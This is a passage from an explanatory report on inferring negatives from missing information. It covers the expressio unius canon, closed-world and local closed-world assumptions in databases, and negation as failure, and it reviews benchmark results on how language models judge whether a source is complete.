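Without instructions on how to interpret the principles, the models tended to make judgements that matched those they made when told to interpret them broadly. Their judgements often differed most from those they made under restrictive instructions, including Negative Implication. This might mean that the models don't usually treat lists as complete. But most of the principles are general statements about good behaviour, which are very different from a list of travel costs, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

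The experiment doesn't isolate expressio unius, because it never varies the circumstances that decide whether the canon applies. A better test would show a model a list of train fares, hotel rooms and meals and ask whether taxis are covered. It would present the list once on its own, once with "including without limitation", and once beside last year's version, which also listed taxis. A model that understood the canon would change its answer, while one that had only learned that lists are exclusive would answer "no taxis" every time. The test should stick to clear cases, because the justices disagreed about how to read the text in both SW General and Esteras.

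## Closed, open and locally closed worlds

A judge has to decide after the event whether a list was complete, but database designers can settle this in advance by choosing what a missing entry will mean and building that choice into the software. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) described the two rules they generally choose between.

Under the open-world assumption, a program answers only with what it can prove from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, it also answers "no" whenever it can't prove "yes". Reiter's example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the flight doesn't connect them.

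The local closed-world assumption came later. It applies the closed-world rule only to the kinds of fact for which somebody has declared the database complete. Take a simple statement s, such as "Ana claimed a taxi in March", and a database D that contains facts and rules. The three assumptions differ only when D entails neither s nor its negation:

- Closed world: s is false.
- Open world: s is unknown.
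- Local closed world: s is false if D is complete for facts of that kind, and otherwise unknown.

Suppose the finance department has declared the March register complete for travel costs but not for equipment, because the IT department submits its claims only once a quarter. The register lists Ana's train fares and her hotel.

| Did Ana claim this in March? | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
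|---|---|---|---|
| A train fare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A taxi | No | Unknown | No |
| A keyboard | No | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why databases leave out the negatives

One of Reiter's examples has four teachers, three students and a table of who teaches whom, which lists four of the twelve possible pairs. If somebody asks which teachers do not teach student B, the sensible answer is the two with no entry for B. But under the open-world assumption the answer is nobody, because nothing in the table proves that any teacher doesn't teach B.

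The school could fix this by storing the eight negative facts as well, but that becomes impractical as a database grows. A company with 400 employees and 30 kinds of expense has 144,000 combinations of employee, expense and month in a year, and nearly all the entries would record that an employee did not claim an expense. The closed-world assumption lets the company store only the claims. Reiter also proved that a program never has to write out the missing negatives. To find who doesn't teach B, it finds who does and removes them from the list of teachers.

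This convenience requires a database with no gaps, as Reiter says. If the school doesn't know whether a certain teacher has a certain student, it can't leave the pair out, because the program will treat the omission as a "no". Reiter thought most applications could meet this condition. That was reasonable for airline timetables, but much less so for the large public collections of facts that people later built from the web.

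### Negation as failure

In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) described a procedure that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails.

Suppose the company's software contains one rule about payment, which is that the company pays a claim if the claim has a receipt and a manager's signature. Ana's hotel claim has a receipt but no signature on record. When she asks whether the company will pay, the program works through these steps:

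1. It looks for a recorded fact that the company will pay this claim, and finds none.
2. It looks for rules that would lead to payment, and finds the one about receipts and signatures.
3. It finds the receipt.
4. It looks for the signature and finds neither a record of one nor a rule that would supply one, so this proof fails.
5. It has no other rule to try, so it answers that the company won't pay.

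The last step treats the rule as the only way to get paid. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook at artint.info, explains that the program in effect treats "if" as "if and only if", a change known as Clark's completion. This is much like reading a list as exclusive under expressio unius, except that the list contains rules, and it can go wrong in the same way. If a director can also approve claims without a signature, and the program has no rule for this, the "no" is unreliable.

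Even a sound "no" of this kind is provisional. If the manager signs on Thursday, a program that answered "no" on Wednesday will answer "yes". In ordinary logic, new information never invalidates a proven conclusion. Logicians call systems in which new information can overturn a conclusion "non-monotonic". In the textbook's example, a program assumes by default that a holiday resort is away from the beach, and drops that conclusion if told that the resort is on the beach.

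Clark's procedure and Reiter's definition usually agree, but they can differ when rules are circular. Suppose Ana and Ben shared a taxi, and the software has only two rules about it: Ana's claim is valid if Ben's is, and Ben's is valid if Ana's is. Neither claim can be proved valid from the database, so under Reiter's definition both are invalid. A program using Clark's procedure answers "no" only when its search for a proof fails, but here the search goes from Ana's claim to Ben's and back without ever finishing. According to artint.info, a program shouldn't draw a negative conclusion in this sort of case anyway, because the "if and only if" version of the rules allows the claims to be both valid or both invalid.

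### A taxi or a bus

Suppose one of Ana's receipts is smudged, and the clerk enters it as "12 March: taxi or bus". The entry is consistent, but the closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction. With no other entry for that day, the register doesn't entail that Ana claimed a taxi, so the assumption adds that she didn't. The register doesn't entail that she claimed a bus either, so the assumption adds that she didn't claim one. The register now implies both that she claimed one of the two and that she claimed neither.

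Reiter found this problem himself and proved that it can't arise in a large class of databases called Horn databases, provided they are consistent to begin with. Each clause in a Horn database asserts at most one thing. A clause can be a plain fact, such as "Ana claimed a hotel", or a rule with a single conclusion, such as "if a claim has a receipt and a signature, the company pays it". An ordinary register meets this condition, but prose often doesn't, since inspectors write sentences like "either the valve or the seal has failed".

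Later versions of the assumption fix this problem by denying less. Under the generalised closed-world assumption, a program doesn't deny a statement if the database entails a set of alternatives that includes it but doesn't entail the set without it. The register entails "taxi or bus" but neither one alone, so the program leaves both open. It can still deny that Ana claimed a hotel that day, because the register entails "taxi or bus" without the hotel as a third alternative. A further extension also denies combinations, so it concludes that she did not claim both a taxi and a bus, as people usually do when they hear "or".

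So a register can list every claim and still leave a question open. If Ana's assistant knows the register is complete and applies the closed-world rule mechanically, it will deny both the taxi and the bus, and be wrong about one of them.

### Closing part of the world

Most records are complete about only some things. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* (Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a computer science department's phone directory, which has every number for the department's own members but only some numbers for outside collaborators. Bart Delvaux is a member with one number listed, so if somebody asks whether a different number is his, the answer is "no". Leen Desmet, from the philosophy department, has two numbers listed but may have a third, so the answer to the same question about her is "unknown".

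The paper calls the area in which a database is complete its window of expertise. A local closed-world assumption has two parts, a kind of fact P and a window W, and it means:

for every x in W, if P(x) is true in the world, then P(x) is in the database.

For the register, P(x) could be "somebody made claim x in March", and the window W could contain all travel claims. A taxi claim by Ana would fall inside W, so if it isn't in the register, she didn't make it. A keyboard claim would fall outside W, so we can't infer anything from its absence. The closed-world assumption is the case where W contains everything, and the open-world assumption is the case where W is empty.

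To use a window, a reader has to know whether the question falls inside it. A parking fine from a business trip might not count as travel. If nobody can tell whether it does, and the document doesn't mention a fine, the right answer to whether Ana got one is "unknown", even though the finance department's declaration is true.

Windows can also depend on one another, and then the exact answers can take very long to compute, so Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues offer a faster method that approximates them. It may miss some certain answers (under-closure, in this report's terms), but it doesn't present an uncertain answer as certain (over-closure).

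An early use of the idea was to stop a program from looking things up twice. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built a software agent that carried out tasks by running UNIX commands. One command lists every file in a folder, so after running it, the agent stored the list with a note that it was complete. When the agent later needed a fact, it first searched its memory. If the fact wasn't there, it answered "false" when a note covered the question and "unknown" when none did.

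On a set of 22 file-handling tasks, nine of them impossible, the agent executed 55 steps with these notes and 724 without them. Without the notes, it couldn't determine that it had already looked everywhere, so it kept looking and ran out of time on eight of the tasks.

The agent also had to know when a note was no longer true. If it compressed a file, it no longer knew the length of every file in the folder, though it still knew which files were there.

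### Completeness statements

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys how people record what a knowledge base covers. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata store facts as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Marie Curie, won award, Franklin Medal". They are far too incomplete for the closed-world assumption. But under a strict open-world assumption, a list of Nobel Peace Prize winners who aren't US citizens would have to be empty, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the knowledge base doesn't record.

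A completeness statement is a pattern with a blank in it, plus the claim that the knowledge base contains every true fact that fits the pattern. For instance, "Marie Curie, advised, *" means that the knowledge base lists everyone she advised. The survey's sample record has eight names, and Louis de Broglie isn't one of them. The completeness statement lets a reader conclude that Curie didn't advise him, which the list alone would leave open.

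The finance department's declaration about travel costs is also a completeness statement. A narrower statement might cover only Ana's claims. Some questions need more than one completeness statement. For example, to work out who in the sales team claimed no taxi in March, the assistant needs complete lists of both the team's members and their taxi claims.

A total can serve much the same purpose. Suppose Ana's March expense form has the line "7 claims attached". If the register shows seven lines for her, it has them all. If it shows five, two are missing, though the total doesn't identify which. Razniewski and colleagues call the proportion present the recall, which in the second case is five sevenths, or about 71%.

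Completeness statements also go out of date, so some include a date, as in "complete until 2018". Whether a reader can assume a list is still complete after that date depends on its subject. A list of Albert Einstein's own publications that was complete in 2018 is probably still complete, but a list of books about Einstein is not. Once all the late claims are in, the March register is more like the list of Einstein's own publications.

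When nobody has declared what is complete, some systems use a rule of thumb called the partial completeness assumption, which treats a record that lists at least one item of some kind as listing them all. It works very well for birthplaces, since a person has only one. In one evaluation that the survey describes, it made automatically generated negative statements 27% more accurate. But the survey's sample record for Curie lists two awards and leaves out her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the rule would wrongly imply that she never won it. The rule would also work poorly for the expense register, because Ana may have a taxi receipt she hasn't submitted even though two train fares are listed.

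### Testing whether models follow the stated rule

In ClosureBench, Belardinelli and colleagues tell the model which assumption applies and which kinds of fact are complete. The model only has to follow these instructions, so an unclear document can't explain a wrong answer about a missing fact.

The test has 320 scenarios in eight settings, including hospital access, libraries and procurement. Each scenario appears once under each of the three assumptions, with the same facts, rules and question, for a total of 960 questions. The model must answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

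The correct answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove the statement. Otherwise, it is "false" if the record expressly denies the statement. If neither applies, the answer depends on the stated assumption. It is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. Under the local assumption, it is "false" if the statement's kind is on the list of complete facts and "unknown" if it isn't.

The paper's worked example is Service F, the software that has passed its tests but has no entry for approval. A rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval. The rule can't apply without the approval, so nothing proves that Service F may go into production, but nothing in the record expressly rules it out either. Whether it may go into production is "unknown" in an open world and "false" in a closed one. In the locally closed version, the prompt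 lists approvals and permissions to deploy as complete, so the answer is again "false".

This answer is "false" because the permissions are complete. If only the approvals were complete, a reader could conclude that Service F has no approval but not that it lacks permission, because the rule gives one way to get permission and doesn't exclude others. Under ClosureBench's rules, the answer would then be "unknown". A program that used Clark's completion would treat the rule as the only way to get permission and answer "no".

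In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the facts alone settle the question, and the answer is the same under all three assumptions. These controls show whether a model can use facts and rules at all, but they also inflate its score. A model that ignored the instructions and always answered "unknown" when a fact was missing would get all 384 control questions right, along with all 192 of the remaining open-world questions and half of the 192 remaining local ones. It would score 672 out of 960, or 70%.

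Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also score by scenario, giving credit only if the model answers all three versions correctly. On the 192 scenarios where the right answer changes between versions, the model that always answers "unknown" scores zero. The table gives this stricter score next to overall accuracy, averaged over three runs. The last two columns cover missing facts under the local assumption.

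| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right, where the answer changes | Local: fact declared complete ("false" is right) | Local: fact not declared complete ("unknown" is right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
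| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Mistral Medium scores 95.6%. It gets about 42 questions wrong in each run, and about 41 of them are local questions about facts that the prompt has declared complete. It typically answers "unknown" when the instructions require "false". The two DeepSeek models often make the same mistake. None of the three is ever wrong when "unknown" is the correct answer, so all their errors under the local assumption are under-closure.

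Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small are less predictable, because they also get many questions wrong when the correct answer is "unknown". Scout's overall accuracy is barely higher than that of the imaginary model that ignores the instructions.

Llama 4 Maverick answers nearly every question correctly. This is good evidence that the questions are clear and the official answers are correct, since it would have missed more on a badly written test. Maverick, a 2025 model, also beat newer DeepSeek and Mistral models, while Llama 4 Scout came last, so performance on this task doesn't simply improve with each new release.

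These scores come from runs at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the model's choice of words. At temperature 1, overall accuracy changed by less than a point for four of the six models. But the stricter score fell from 77.4% to 61.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 68.8% to 59.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, drops that would hardly show in either model's overall accuracy.

### Asking, choosing a source and keeping up

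Belardinelli and colleagues also tested decisions that depend on the answer. In the first extension, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. It should ask for more information about Service F's request in the open-world version and deny the request in the other two.

The second extension splits the evidence between source A, which is complete for certain kinds of fact, and source B, which is partial. The model has to answer the question, pick the source that settles it, and state whether the missing fact counts as false or stays open. Ana's assistant would face the same problem if it had the finance department's register and a colleague's notes from the trip.

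The third extension consists of 100 three-turn conversations. In the first turn, no kind of fact is complete, so the missing fact is unknown. In the second, every kind is complete, so the fact is false. In the third, only some kinds are complete. In half of the conversations these still include the missing fact's kind, so the answer should stay "false", and in the other half they don't, so it should go back to "unknown".

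The table shows how often each model made the main errors.

| Model | Asked for information when it should have denied | Treated a complete source as open | Treated a partial source as complete | Dropped a correct "false" in the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| Mistral Small | 39.0% | 77.0% | 8.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1% | 4.7% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
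| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4% | 28.6% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of these errors are under-closure, as in the main test, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is an exception. With two sources, it rarely failed to use the complete one, but in 29.7% of the cases where the fact should have stayed open, it treated the partial source as complete. In the main test, the same model was never wrong about open facts under the local assumption. A developer who had seen only those results might have expected it to be too cautious with two sources, rather than too quick to treat a partial source as complete.

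The models had almost no trouble with the second turn of the conversations, when everything became complete. They struggled when the list of complete facts got shorter. For example, the finance department might first declare the whole March register complete, then write again to say that the equipment claims are late but the travel claims are all in. The correction doesn't affect Ana's taxi, so the answer is still that she didn't claim one. Mistral Medium went back to "unknown" in a third of such cases, and Scout in nearly all of them. They may have taken any retreat from completeness as a reason to doubt everything, though the scores alone can't confirm that.

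### How far the results reach

A script generated the scenarios from templates, so their wording varies little. Belardinelli and colleagues did not test more natural paraphrases. They describe their results as a measure of how well models follow stated rules about missing facts, not of reasoning in general. In the extensions, the model names an action but doesn't carry it out.

Following a stated rule is also easier than inferring completeness from ordinary language, which readers usually have to do because hardly any travel policy lists the kinds of fact it is complete for. Min and colleagues test this inference separately. The local version is also simpler than many real cases because it declares a whole kind of fact complete or not, whereas the phone directory was complete for some people's numbers and incomplete for others'.

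Under the prompt, a model gives an "answer" and then a "rationale". A model that does no reasoning beforehand would therefore have to answer before working through the rules, which may have lowered some models' scores.

The six model configurations come from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the scores don't show how well the strongest current models follow these rules. Given Maverick's result, some of them would probably do very well.

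## Is the document complete for this question?

The finance department declared the March register complete for travel costs, so Ana's assistant did not have to judge what it covered. Without such a declaration, the reader has to judge a document's coverage from its title, source and type.

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA, released in August 2026, to test this judgement. It is based on the rule that when a source doesn't mention something, a reader may answer "no" only if the source is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. The scope of a question is everything that could make its answer "yes". For "Did Ana claim a taxi in March?", it is every claim Ana made in March.

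In symbols, take a question q and a source E that contains nothing to support a "yes". Write S(q) for the scope of the question and S(E) for the scope of the source:

- If E is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E), the answer is "no".
- Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Their example of the conference index and the keyword search has a third version, an index of the main track alone. In all three versions, the reader sees the same titles, and the question is whether a paper in any track had "calibrated retrieval" in its title.

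| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Does its scope contain the question's? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search, all tracks | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The main-track index is easy to misread because it lists every main-track paper, but the paper in question could have appeared in another track. A source can cover more than the question does, so a full index of ten years of the conference would also justify a "no". Completeness matters only for negative answers. If one of the twenty search results had the phrase in its title, the answer would be "yes", however many papers the search had missed.

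CROWN-QA includes mismatches of period, hierarchy, population and attribute, and even a complete expense register can mismatch a question in each of these ways. The March register can't show that Ana claimed no taxi in the first quarter. The sales team's register can't show that nobody in the company claimed one. A register of employees' claims leaves out contractors, and a register of paid claims leaves out refused ones.

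The rule is stricter than the probabilistic account of silence. An index that lacks one title out of five hundred isn't complete, so the rule gives "unknown", although the phrase's absence is still strong evidence that no such paper exists. Answering "probably not" would give the reader more information than either answer CROWN-QA allows.

### Identical facts, different sources

The main part of the test has 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, and neither contains the fact asked about. Only the description of the source differs, so "no" is right for one and "unknown" for the other. In half of the pairs, the source in the "unknown" example is partial, and in the other half it is complete but covers the wrong scope. The records are invented and cover students, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal and policy rules, and catalogues.

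If every complete source came with the words "this is the complete list", a model could pass by looking for the word "complete". Min and colleagues therefore signalled coverage in four ways:

- an explicit statement, such as "this is the complete list"
- a paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind
- the type of source alone, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest"
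- a distraction, in which the text prominently mentions a complete source, but this doesn't establish that the evidence shown covers the question

They scored the two kinds of error separately. The over-closure rate is the share of "unknown" questions that the model answers "no". The under-closure rate is the share of "no" questions that it answers "unknown". Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two rates, provided every answer is readable. A stricter score counts the pairs in which the model gets both answers right.

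With a prompt that didn't explain the rule, over-closure was 37.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for Gemma-4-12B. Under-closure was lower for all three, at 21.6%, 11.8% and 0.9%. The models got both answers right in 42.8%, 47.6% and 23.2% of the pairs.

These default figures may partly reflect a confusing prompt. Models had to decide whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and choose between the labels "CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE" and "UNKNOWN", which the prompt didn't define. A model could take the first label to mean only that it had looked and found nothing. Haiku's over-closure fell to 13.3% when the prompt spelled out the rule, so the undefined labels probably caused some of its earlier errors.

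### A master index and a highlights digest

Spelling out the rule helped much less when the type of source was the only clue. In one of these pairs, the question is whether the conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, which come from the master index of the proceedings in one version and from the highlights digest in the other.

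On the four main prompts that Min and colleagues report in detail, the three models answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the complete sources of this type, but for only 0% to 28% of the partial ones. They usually answered "no" to both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku got every pair right when the text stated whether the source was complete or partial, but only 15.1% of pairs when it had to infer this from the type of source.

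Some of these questions are debatable, but ambiguity alone doesn't explain the failure. The official answers follow from how the team built the examples, and there are no human scores for comparison. A reader might suspect that three titles from a "master index" are an excerpt, or that an "activity feed" lists all the activity. But a "highlights digest" is hard to read as a complete list, and the models were right about those digests at most 32% of the time.

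The models detected a wrong scope in a complete source more easily than they detected a partial source. With the unexplained prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both examples in 67.9% of the pairs with a partial source, but in only 13.3% of the pairs with a mismatched scope. Comparing the question with the source usually reveals a mismatch, such as "all tracks" in one and "main track" in the other, but recognising a digest as partial requires knowledge of what digests are like.

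### What each prompt traded away

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts in all. The table gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
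| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second look | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate, with reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Telling the model to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved Qwen's over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Having Qwen review its own answer pushed it further in the same direction. When the type of source was the only clue, Qwen then answered "unknown" for 57.7% of the partial sources, but also for about 46% of the complete ones. It had become more reluctant to say "no" without getting much better at telling the two kinds of source apart. The same review made Gemma over-close more.

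Step-by-step reasoning offered a better trade-off. It sharply reduced under-closure for Qwen and Haiku with little change in over-closure, and it nearly halved Gemma's over-closure. But it lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for Qwen and 5.8 for Haiku on partial sources when only the type of source indicated that it was incomplete.

The certificate is a short form that the model fills in instead of choosing an answer. The first field gives the scope of the question, the second gives what the evidence covers and whether that coverage is complete, and the third gives whether the evidence covers the whole question. A program turns the third field into "no" or "unknown". Compared with the plain rule, the certificate raised balanced accuracy for Qwen and Haiku but lowered it for Gemma.

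The form can also help show where the mistakes begin. In the wrong certificates, the first faulty field was most often the description of the evidence (50.1% of Qwen's errors, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's). About a quarter of each model's errors began with the scope of the question. In the rest, which made up 30.7% of Haiku's errors but only 1.3% of Gemma's, the model described both scopes adequately and still drew the wrong conclusion.

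A script checked the fields, and what a model writes on a form may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the pattern fits the results for digests and indexes, because the models made most of their mistakes in describing the source.

When the text mentioned a complete source as a distraction, asking for reasoning before the certificate lowered accuracy on the partial examples by 29.8 points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku. Perhaps the longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to confuse the complete source with the evidence they were given, but the experiment doesn't test this.

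### Real proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues also made 533 sets of three examples from real documents, 266 from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and 267 from US drug labels. For the proceedings, each question covers two collections of papers. One example lists every title from both collections, another lists every title from only one, and the third lists some titles from each. These sets are less controlled than the invented pairs because the visible text changes along with its coverage.

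The table shows the share of correct answers on the proceedings for three of the prompts.

| Model and prompt | Both collections ("no") | One collection ("unknown") | Selection from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no explanation | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, rule | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, certificate | 93.2% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Haiku, no explanation | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
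| Haiku, certificate | 95.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Gemma, no explanation | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, certificate | 100% | 98.9% | 1.9% |

With the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" to everything, including all the complete indexes, while Haiku began to answer "no" to almost everything. The certificate let all three models handle the single collection, but Haiku and Gemma still mistook a selection of titles for the whole list. Qwen did well on all three versions with the certificate, although it had scored only 18.6% with the same prompt on the invented partial sources that it had to recognise by type. A developer who chose a prompt based on one of these tests could therefore find that it does badly on the other.

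The drug-label questions ask whether a section of the label contains an exact phrase. For atropine, the phrase is "Impaired Renal Function" and the section is the one on warnings and precautions. Answering "no" is justified when the model is given the whole section, but not when it is given only a subsection on blood pressure. In the third version, the model is given the label's opening summary, which includes a warning that it leaves out some of the information needed to use the drug. Despite this warning, Haiku gave the right answer for only 19.9% of these summaries with the plain rule. With the certificate, it was right for 95.9%.

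Even a correct "no" shows only that the phrase isn't in that section. It doesn't show that atropine is safe for patients with kidney disease, because the label might describe a risk to them in other words.

### Do larger models judge coverage better?

Qwen, Haiku and Gemma are all small models, and there don't seem to be any published CROWN-QA scores for larger ones. The closest evidence comes from agents that use search tools. An agent that receives one record from a search has to judge whether it is the only match.

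In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched. An agent that cancels one without asking has treated it as the only match. The researchers tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking.

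| What the agent could see | Three newest models | Earlier models, average |
|---|---|---|
| One record and no sign of others | 93–100% | 79% |
| One record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 38–81% | 84% |
| One record, with a note that others may match | 3–14% | 79% |
| One record and a count of two | 0% | 54% |
| Both records | 0% | 20% |

The top row isn't clear evidence of over-closure, because the tool had the same description as one that returned every match. An agent that trusted the description had reason to think it had seen every match. The next row is more worrying, because the newest models were told that the tool returned only the first match and still often went ahead. They responded much more to a similar warning when it came with the result.

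A tool's output can also be incomplete in ways that no reader could detect from the output alone. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive with 4,772 documents indexed under 1920. Its search tool fetched at most twenty, and the output began "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the output of such searches and did not let them search again. In 62% of their answers, the models claimed more than the search supported, for example by giving twenty as the total for the archive. They never did so when the output included the true total and a warning that the list was incomplete.

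Another tool in the archive stopped searching a document after a million characters but reported that it had searched the full text. In one transcript, the word in question began 72 characters past the limit. The models made an unsupported claim in all 120 answers based on such reports, and in 8% of answers after Jeffries corrected the wording. The models' only information about coverage in those 120 answers was false, so the errors don't show bad judgement. The corrected wording also included instructions on what not to claim, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone.

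A model should be similarly careful with an empty result. In *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of tools that fail without reporting an error, agents gave a false negative in 41% of such failures, and in 28% they did so without hedging.

Larger models therefore respond well when the evidence comes with a clear statement of its limits. None of these studies shows whether they would recognise that a digest of highlights is incomplete without such a statement.

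### Why a model can't just decline to answer

Earlier research on missing information mostly tests whether a model declines to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight, which the dose depends on. The main score is recall, the share of such questions that a model declines to answer definitively. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones, and two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

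In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The ideal model answers correctly when it can and otherwise abstains. In their tests, giving models retrieved documents made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions when it had no documents and on 52% when it had them. Models often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

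Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) also treat abstention as the goal in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They removed the relevant articles from a large index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models declined 83.7% of the questions, up from 24.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% and mostly answered from memory, correctly in 39% of cases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies a similar standard to actions and gives an agent credit for reporting that a tool it needs has failed.

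Declining to answer is right in these situations. Chandradevan and colleagues had deliberately made the index incomplete, so what it left out was not evidence about the world. But if a complete expense register returns nothing for Ana's taxi, a model that answers "I don't know" is making a mistake.

A model that always declined to answer would get perfect recall on AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, which would reveal the problem, but their test doesn't include matched cases in which the document's silence justifies a "no". On CROWN-QA, the same model would have an over-closure rate of 0% and an under-closure rate of 100%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and it wouldn't get any pairs right. A model that always answered "no" would have the same balanced accuracy and also get no pairs right.

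The idea of sufficient context is consistent with this, because a complete index with no matching title is sufficient for the answer "no". But Joren and colleagues didn't vary the document's coverage while keeping the question and the facts fixed, so their results can't show whether a model can distinguish omissions that justify an answer from those that don't.

### Why two tests find opposite errors

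On CROWN-QA's invented records, the models' default mistake was over-closure, which means treating an incomplete source as complete, while most of the models tested on ClosureBench mainly made the opposite mistake, under-closure. ClosureBench's prompts state which kinds of fact are complete. In CROWN-QA, a model has to work out what a source covers, and it can mistake a selective digest for a complete index.

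In the CROWN-QA pairs, only the description of the source changes, so a model that answers "no" to both has failed to use that description properly. In ClosureBench, a model has failed to follow an instruction if it answers "unknown" about a missing fact when facts of that kind were declared complete. Neither design shows why the models lean towards "no" in CROWN-QA and "unknown" in ClosureBench.

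One possible reason is that a list of titles looks like an ordinary lookup, where people usually answer "no" if they don't find the item. ClosureBench's formal facts and rules look more like a logic exercise, where "unknown" is often the right answer for anything unproved. Another possible reason is that Belardinelli and colleagues offered three possible answers, while Min and colleagues offered only two. These explanations are conjecture, and more than one could be right.

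Haiku's results partly support the idea that stating a rule encourages under-closure. When the prompt for the invented records included the rule, Haiku's over-closure fell from 40.8% to 13.3% and under-closure rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, so under-closure became the more common error. The questions and facts were the same, so the prompt caused the change. But Qwen and Gemma still over-closed more often than they under-closed.

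The studies also tested different models. CROWN-QA used models from Alibaba, Anthropic and Google, and ClosureBench used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta. How these companies train their models may explain some of the difference in results. A fixed tendency in each model can't explain all of it, because the errors of Alibaba's Qwen changed direction between documents. With the unexplained prompt, Qwen mostly over-closed on the invented records, but on the real proceedings it answered "unknown" for 65% of the complete indexes.

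A better comparison would give the same models the same register and the same three possible answers. In one version, the prompt would declare the register complete for travel costs. In another, the only clue would be a title such as "March expense ledger" or "March expense highlights". If the models were too reluctant to rule out unlisted costs with the declaration and too ready to rule them out with the titles, the likely cause would be how the coverage was indicated. Until someone runs this test, a general instruction to be more cautious is a risky fix, since it would have helped Qwen with the invented digests but made it worse with the real indexes.

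## Terms a contract omits

CROWN-QA and ClosureBench both accept "unknown" as an answer, but a judge deciding a lawsuit can't give it. Suppose Ana's employer hires a taxi firm for a year to drive its staff to the airport. The contract sets the fares but doesn't mention closed airports. One morning a storm closes the airport. The driver waits outside Ana's house for an hour, then goes home, and the firm bills the employer. If the employer refuses to pay and the firm sues, the judge has to rule for one of them.

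No real contract covers everything, so the law must have default rules, though it can choose their content. Even refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would be a default rule, as FindLaw points out, because it would fix what the parties owe each other when their contract doesn't specify it.

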